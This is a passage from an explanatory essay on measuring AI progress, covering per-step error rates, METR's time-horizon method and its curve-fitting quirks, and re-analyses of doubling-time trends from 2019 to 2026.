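*LEAD* shows how this can happen. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was uniformly low, at most 8% on any move for puzzles of up to 12 discs. In the checkers puzzle, the models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time, o4-mini from 12 checkers of each colour and GPT-5.2 at 15. The hard moves often differed between models. A hypothetical model with an error rate of 0.2% on every step except the 40th, which it gets wrong 60% of the time, would have an accuracy of 92% at 39 steps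 and 37% at 40. A successor that only lowers the error rate on that step to 0.2% would raise the half-success depth from 39 to 346, but the depth at a 95% threshold would stay at 25. The gain would be real, but a task family whose problems don't contain that step might not show it at all.

The second test is to measure depth in a different unit, for example discs instead of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A real jump should be larger than the gains of earlier generations in both units.

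The scoring rule is the third thing to vary. A tester can mark every step as well as the final answer, correct for guessing, and add enough problems to distinguish a low score from zero. Repeated attempts also help, because a model can improve either by solving problems that no earlier model could solve or by solving familiar ones more consistently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures these two kinds of improvement separately, along with the number of tokens per solution, and finds that newer models do solve harder tasks. A jump that appears only when all 20 attempts must succeed is a gain in consistency.

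The fourth test concerns both axes of the graph. With depth on a logarithmic vertical axis, a jump appears as a break in the straight line. The choice of horizontal axis also matters, because generations are not equally spaced in computation. If a developer tripled computation with each generation up to the third and then used thirty times as much for the fourth, the fourth model will appear to jump when depth is plotted by generation, even if it falls on the line when depth is plotted by computation.

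Finally, the accuracy-depth curve may change shape as well as position. If a new model no longer loses track in long problems, or its accuracy no longer drops sharply at a particular depth, its ratio of 80% depth to half-success depth will differ from its predecessor's. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) made this comparison for recent leading models, measuring task length in human working time. It found that the curve had mostly stretched without changing shape, as it would if the error rate of every step had fallen by the same proportion. That result is consistent with steady progress but does not prove it, since the self-correcting model in the table also keeps the same shape.

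Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the mechanism behind a jump, as Baherwani and colleagues did by transplanting attention patterns. For commercial models, outsiders can sometimes compare several sizes from the same generation. If only one of them shows the jump, luck in training is a more plausible explanation than a new method that the developer applied to all of them.

### Does the smooth metric measure what users need?

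A smooth metric can be irrelevant to the person using the model. Someone who needs a 100-step calculation to be right gains nothing from an answer with one wrong digit instead of two. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a continuous curve can contain a jump that matters in practice when it rises above a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that people's preferences may have thresholds, but say they know of no study that measures this.

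The right measure depends on how people use the model. With the five imaginary generations, a user who can check answers automatically and retry would need on average about 4,200, 59, 7.5, 2.7 and 1.7 attempts to solve a problem at depth 100. The first generation is probably too expensive for any purpose and the last is cheap, but which generation is the first worth using depends on the price of an attempt and the value of a solution. The jump in usefulness is real, but it comes from the user's budget rather than from a sudden change in the model.

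A user who checks each step and corrects any error before the model continues would make an average of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 corrections in a 100-step job across the five generations. The number of corrections falls in proportion to the error rate, so the smooth metric is also the useful one for supervised work.

Forecasters have the strongest reason to track the error rate per step. Someone who had measured it for the first three generations could have predicted the fourth generation's score of 37% at depth 100. The earlier scores at that depth, 0.02%, 1.7% and 13%, are much less useful for predicting it, and a small test might have reported the first two as zero. The forecast would still be wrong for a model that learned to correct itself, because that change could not be predicted from the earlier error rates.

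## Human working time as a common unit across tasks

Proof steps, moves and grid sizes don't convert into one another, so a model that can carry out 127 moves in the Tower of Hanoi and answer Prolog queries at depth 8 has no single depth for both. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability. Its 50% horizon is therefore a half-success depth in minutes or hours. METR has estimated horizons for models from 2019 to 2026.

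Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They do not test deduction, and a two-hour debugging job has no agreed number of dependent steps. The time horizon is still relevant to reasoning depth because it is the most developed way to measure different kinds of tasks on one scale.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on problems from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter tasks. METR's contractors average about five years of experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR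 has no valid human time, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian report that this applies to 29% of tasks in the 228-task set.

Human time measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repetition doesn't make a task longer. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split them up. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Human time comes closest to counting dependent steps on tasks like this.

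Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person *t* minutes,

success probability = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, *b*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability equal to any threshold *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon at that threshold:

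*h* × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^(1/*b*)

If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. If *b* is smaller, the curve is flatter and the horizons are further apart. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fit gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies *b* is about 0.6.

### Two parameters for every threshold

The 50% and 80% horizons are both calculated from the same *h* and *b*, so they are not independent measurements. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model improves on tasks so long that it still usually fails them, because the improvement flattens the fitted curve.

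Results on easy tasks affect the 50% horizon in the same way. In March, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. A model with those results would be better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours.

The fitting procedure causes this because it penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Suppose the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on an easy task, and the model fails one of ten attempts. The penalty for each attempt is minus the logarithm of the probability the curve gave to its result, and the ten penalties add up to 6.9. If the curve had predicted 90%, the total would have been 3.3. To reduce the penalty, the procedure flattens the whole curve. That lowers the 80% horizon, and for a model near the limit of the task set it also raises the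 50% horizon, since there are few very long tasks to constrain the curve. Opus 4.6's occasional failures on easy tasks therefore added three hours to its headline figure.

The formula shows how far the two versions of Opus 4.6 diverge at stricter thresholds.

| Threshold | Actual results | Perfect below 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 2 hours 5 minutes |
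| 90% | 18 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |

The two 99% figures differ by a factor of about 13, and both are extrapolations. The second is plainly wrong, since a model that never failed a task under 15 minutes would get a 99% horizon of 4 minutes. This is one reason METR doesn't report 99% horizons. METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, in line with the 3/*n* rule for runs without a failure. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

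METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve to Opus 4.6's results, including a simple rolling average. The 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same curve steepness for every model. This makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so both give the same ranking of generations and the same growth rate. METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates is therefore weaker support for the trend than two separate measurements would be.

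### Does a constant error rate explain the curve?

Ord's 2025 half-life paper applied the constant-error model to METR's data, treating each minute of human working time as one step. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be 59 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 19 minutes, while METR's fit gave 15 minutes. Ord considered this reasonable agreement for such a simple model.

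In METR's March 2026 estimates, reported in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons on the same tasks are about 55 minutes at 50% reliability and 20 minutes at 80%. A constant error rate would predict about 18 minutes at 80%, so the model now does slightly better than predicted, whereas in the earlier estimates it did slightly worse. This is probably because METR corrected its fitting mistake that month, which had generally lowered 80% horizons. A gap of a few minutes in either direction is too small to test Ord's hypothesis.

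The gap is much larger for Opus 4.6, where a constant error rate predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, over three times the fitted 70 minutes. Ord had abandoned the hypothesis by then, having concluded in February 2026 that agents' error rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". An agent that gets through the first hour of a task without failing would then be less likely to fail in the next.

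Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a horizon curve cannot establish that the error rate falls during a task. Suppose the error rate is a constant 0.5% per minute on half of all tasks and a constant 5% per minute on the other half. On very short tasks, the average error rate is 2.75% per minute. Among hour-long tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easier half, so the curve falls as if the error rate were about 0.8% per minute. The rate seems to decline although it is constant within every task.

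Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with *b* of 1 or less could arise from such a mixture. That covers every model whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, including Opus 4.6. The same curve could also come from error rates that rise within each task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 80% and 50% horizons, 15 and 59 minutes, have a ratio of almost exactly a quarter. In its later figures the ratio is above a quarter, which Zhao's model can fit only with a rising error rate.

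Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether a model's error rate changes as the task goes on. If the rate stays constant within each task, requiring two successes instead of one cuts the 50% horizon exactly in half, even when some tasks are harder than others. A falling error rate would cut the horizon by more than half, and a rising one by less.

In METR's public data, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the original task set, the estimates pointed clearly to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts from separate batches. In the larger 2026 set, that comparison was possible for five leading models, and three of them showed a clear rise. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. Another analysis that Zhao cites required four successes and found that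 horizons shrank by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant rate implies a factor of 4.

These results may occur because errors compound as an agent works, as Guo, Wu and Yiu found in their sorting puzzle. Another possibility is that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it, which would make agents repeatedly fail the same long tasks. METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because each of its tasks exists at only one length. Computer-generated chains can vary in length, so they remain the better tool for studying how errors accumulate.

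### Equal times, unequal difficulty

Human working time is not a reliable common unit across different kinds of tasks, because tasks that take people equally long are not always equally hard for a model. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to read and operate a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. On that basis, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes for visual computer use. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

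For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human barely predicts whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and that a large study of ordinary work tasks found the same. METR reports that OpenAI saw no relation between the price of paid freelance software jobs and a model's success rate on them, although the price should roughly reflect the hours involved. METR has no explanation for this.

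In METR's set of 228 software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rose steadily with human working time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve estimated from the results of 26 models on all the tasks. They gave each task its own difficulty, allowed related tasks to have similar difficulties, and accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts at one task to agree.

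A model whose horizon grows from 4 to 15 minutes has almost doubled its horizon twice on METR's chart, but by this estimate it has barely improved on tasks of any length. The correction matters most for six models from about the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and it moves some of their horizon estimates outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

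Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that makes no reference to time. After they rescaled these scores to minutes, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. By fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, METR seems to have measured general ability on this set of tasks. A published horizon of eight minutes may therefore rank a model correctly without accurately predicting how it does on eight-minute tasks.

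The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times are more likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 and for the roughly 85% of tasks that METR keeps private.

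| Data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| All tasks, adjusted for noise | 7 hours 38 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | 61 minutes |

In the last row, the 50% horizon is less than half the headline figure, while the 80% horizon barely changes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out that noise has no effect on the 50% figure. The difference between private and public tasks comes almost entirely from five public machine-learning problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the difference shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

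A model's time horizon depends on the test conditions as well as the type of task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a test that is closer to measuring reasoning depth. The test includes puzzles that need several reasoning steps in sequence, such as looking up one item to find the next, and the model must answer without writing out any reasoning. The paper estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes, although the model has nearly saturated the test. On METR's tasks, with tools and room to reason, the same model's horizon is about a working week, which is 80 times as long as 30 minutes.

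### One horizon per family, or a scale without time

A single time horizon hides differences between task families, so a tester can fit a separate curve for each family. When METR did this across several fields, it found similar exponential growth in the horizons, but their lengths differed greatly. This approach keeps human working time as an intuitive unit and shows where a model is weak. However, it gives several horizons instead of one, and people must be timed on tasks from every family.

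*BRIDGE* (2026) avoids most of the need to time people by estimating human completion time from how well models do on a task. By its estimates, the best models of late 2025 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 40 minutes to just over an hour, and that length had been doubling every six to seven months. The method requires a stable relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. At least on METR's tasks, the two are barely related between 2 and 30 minutes, so estimated times in that range deserve the least trust.

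Item-response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, without using time. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty, both on the same scale. A one-unit gain in ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, which is not true of a gain measured in human time.

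The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies this approach to many benchmarks at once. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the tests they share link the other results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR used the index in its November assessment of Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Because the index covers so many benchmarks, its scores don't correspond to anything a user could recognise, such as an hour's work. A single ability score also assumes that tests rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for every model, and the gap between software and screen work shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

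*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses 18 scales instead of one. Each scale has a written rubric for rating how much a question demands of one ability, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A model's score on a scale is the level of demand at which it would succeed about half the time. This separates reasoning from knowledge, which neither METR's horizon nor Epoch's index does. But a language model assigns the ratings, and the levels depend on how well the rubrics describe difficulty. For measuring only dependent steps, the logical-reasoning scale is more relevant than working hours, but a direct count of steps in a computer-generated problem is more precise than either.

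### The trend from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. Their best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that their horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

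The two figures are roughly consistent. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours is a 48-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. The two publications were 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 3.6 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only about six hours.

The update also includes open-ended tasks, whose results METR can't check automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a clear test of success.

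#### Levels and rates

In a re-analysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in human times, tasks that no person completed, and failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

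An error that multiplies every task's length by the same amount does not affect the doubling time, because it shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months, but it does not change which model is ahead.

An error in human times that grows with task length would distort the estimated growth rate, and the longest tasks have the least reliable timings. In January, METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. If recorded times were instead 2.3 times too long for the longest tasks and accurate for the shortest, spreading that error over METR's original 10,000-fold range of task lengths would lengthen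 the estimated doubling time by only about 10%. If the whole error built up between task lengths of 50 minutes and 40 hours, the doubling time since early 2025 would be 4.6 months instead of 3.6. The long-run growth since 2019 is therefore much more certain than the size of the recent acceleration. Some acceleration would remain even with this error, and Epoch's index, which uses no human times, also points to one.

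#### Where models and people cross

A proposal on LessWrong uses METR's data to define a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people who attempted it. This is where the model's success curve crosses the human one. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The faster growth is largely a matter of geometry. If both curves follow METR's formula, each becomes a straight line when the logarithm of the odds of success is plotted against the logarithm of task length. People's success declines more gently, so the two lines cross at a shallow angle. When a model's 50% horizon doubles, the crossing point moves by

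2^(*b* / (*b* − *a*))

where *b* is the steepness of the model's curve and *a* that of the human curve. The ratio of the two doubling times, 3.6, is what this formula gives if *a* is 72% of *b*. At 60%, the crossing point would double every 2.7 months, and at 80% every 1.4 months. If the lines were parallel, they would never cross.

The question behind the proposal is sensible, because a model only needs to beat the available person to be useful. But the answer depends heavily on how often people fail, and METR has poor data on this. It leaves out failed attempts because its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. The 1.9-month figure is therefore weak evidence that progress is faster than the 50% horizon implies.

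#### Shapes that the data can't separate

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that several forms of growth fit the horizons about equally well. Kwa and colleagues had ruled out linear growth, and METR has seen no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. It remains unclear whether each doubling takes as long as the last or less time. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months on two paths. On the first path, every later doubling also takes 3.6 months, while on the second, each takes 10% less time than the one before. After about 11 months, the horizon on the second path is 1.3 times the horizon on the first, well within METR's margin of error, which has usually been a factor of two in each direction. It is 14 times as long after 24 months and infinite after 36.

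Forecasts depend on how quickly successive doublings of task length become easier. METR notes that changing this one parameter moves a well-known forecast of fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050. METR also mentions an argument that growth will accelerate, because an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but not by any particular date.

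Moss also claims that METR overstates horizons at the 80% threshold about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. This is hard to reconcile with METR's own checks, in which alternative fits changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by no more than a factor of about two. One of those fits was a rolling average of actual success rates, which includes the hard tasks and assumes no curve. Even if Moss is right, a tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the current pace, which is consistent with Moss's own estimate that the correction would shift forecasts by at most about a year.

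The conclusions that still hold after these re-analyses are about software tasks with checkable results. Horizons on these tasks have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, by a factor of thousands over several model generations. Errors in the human times could not plausibly account for that much growth. The recent doubling time is probably between three and five months. Each model's 50% horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a lead of 10% or 20% over the previous best model is weak evidence of a real improvement.
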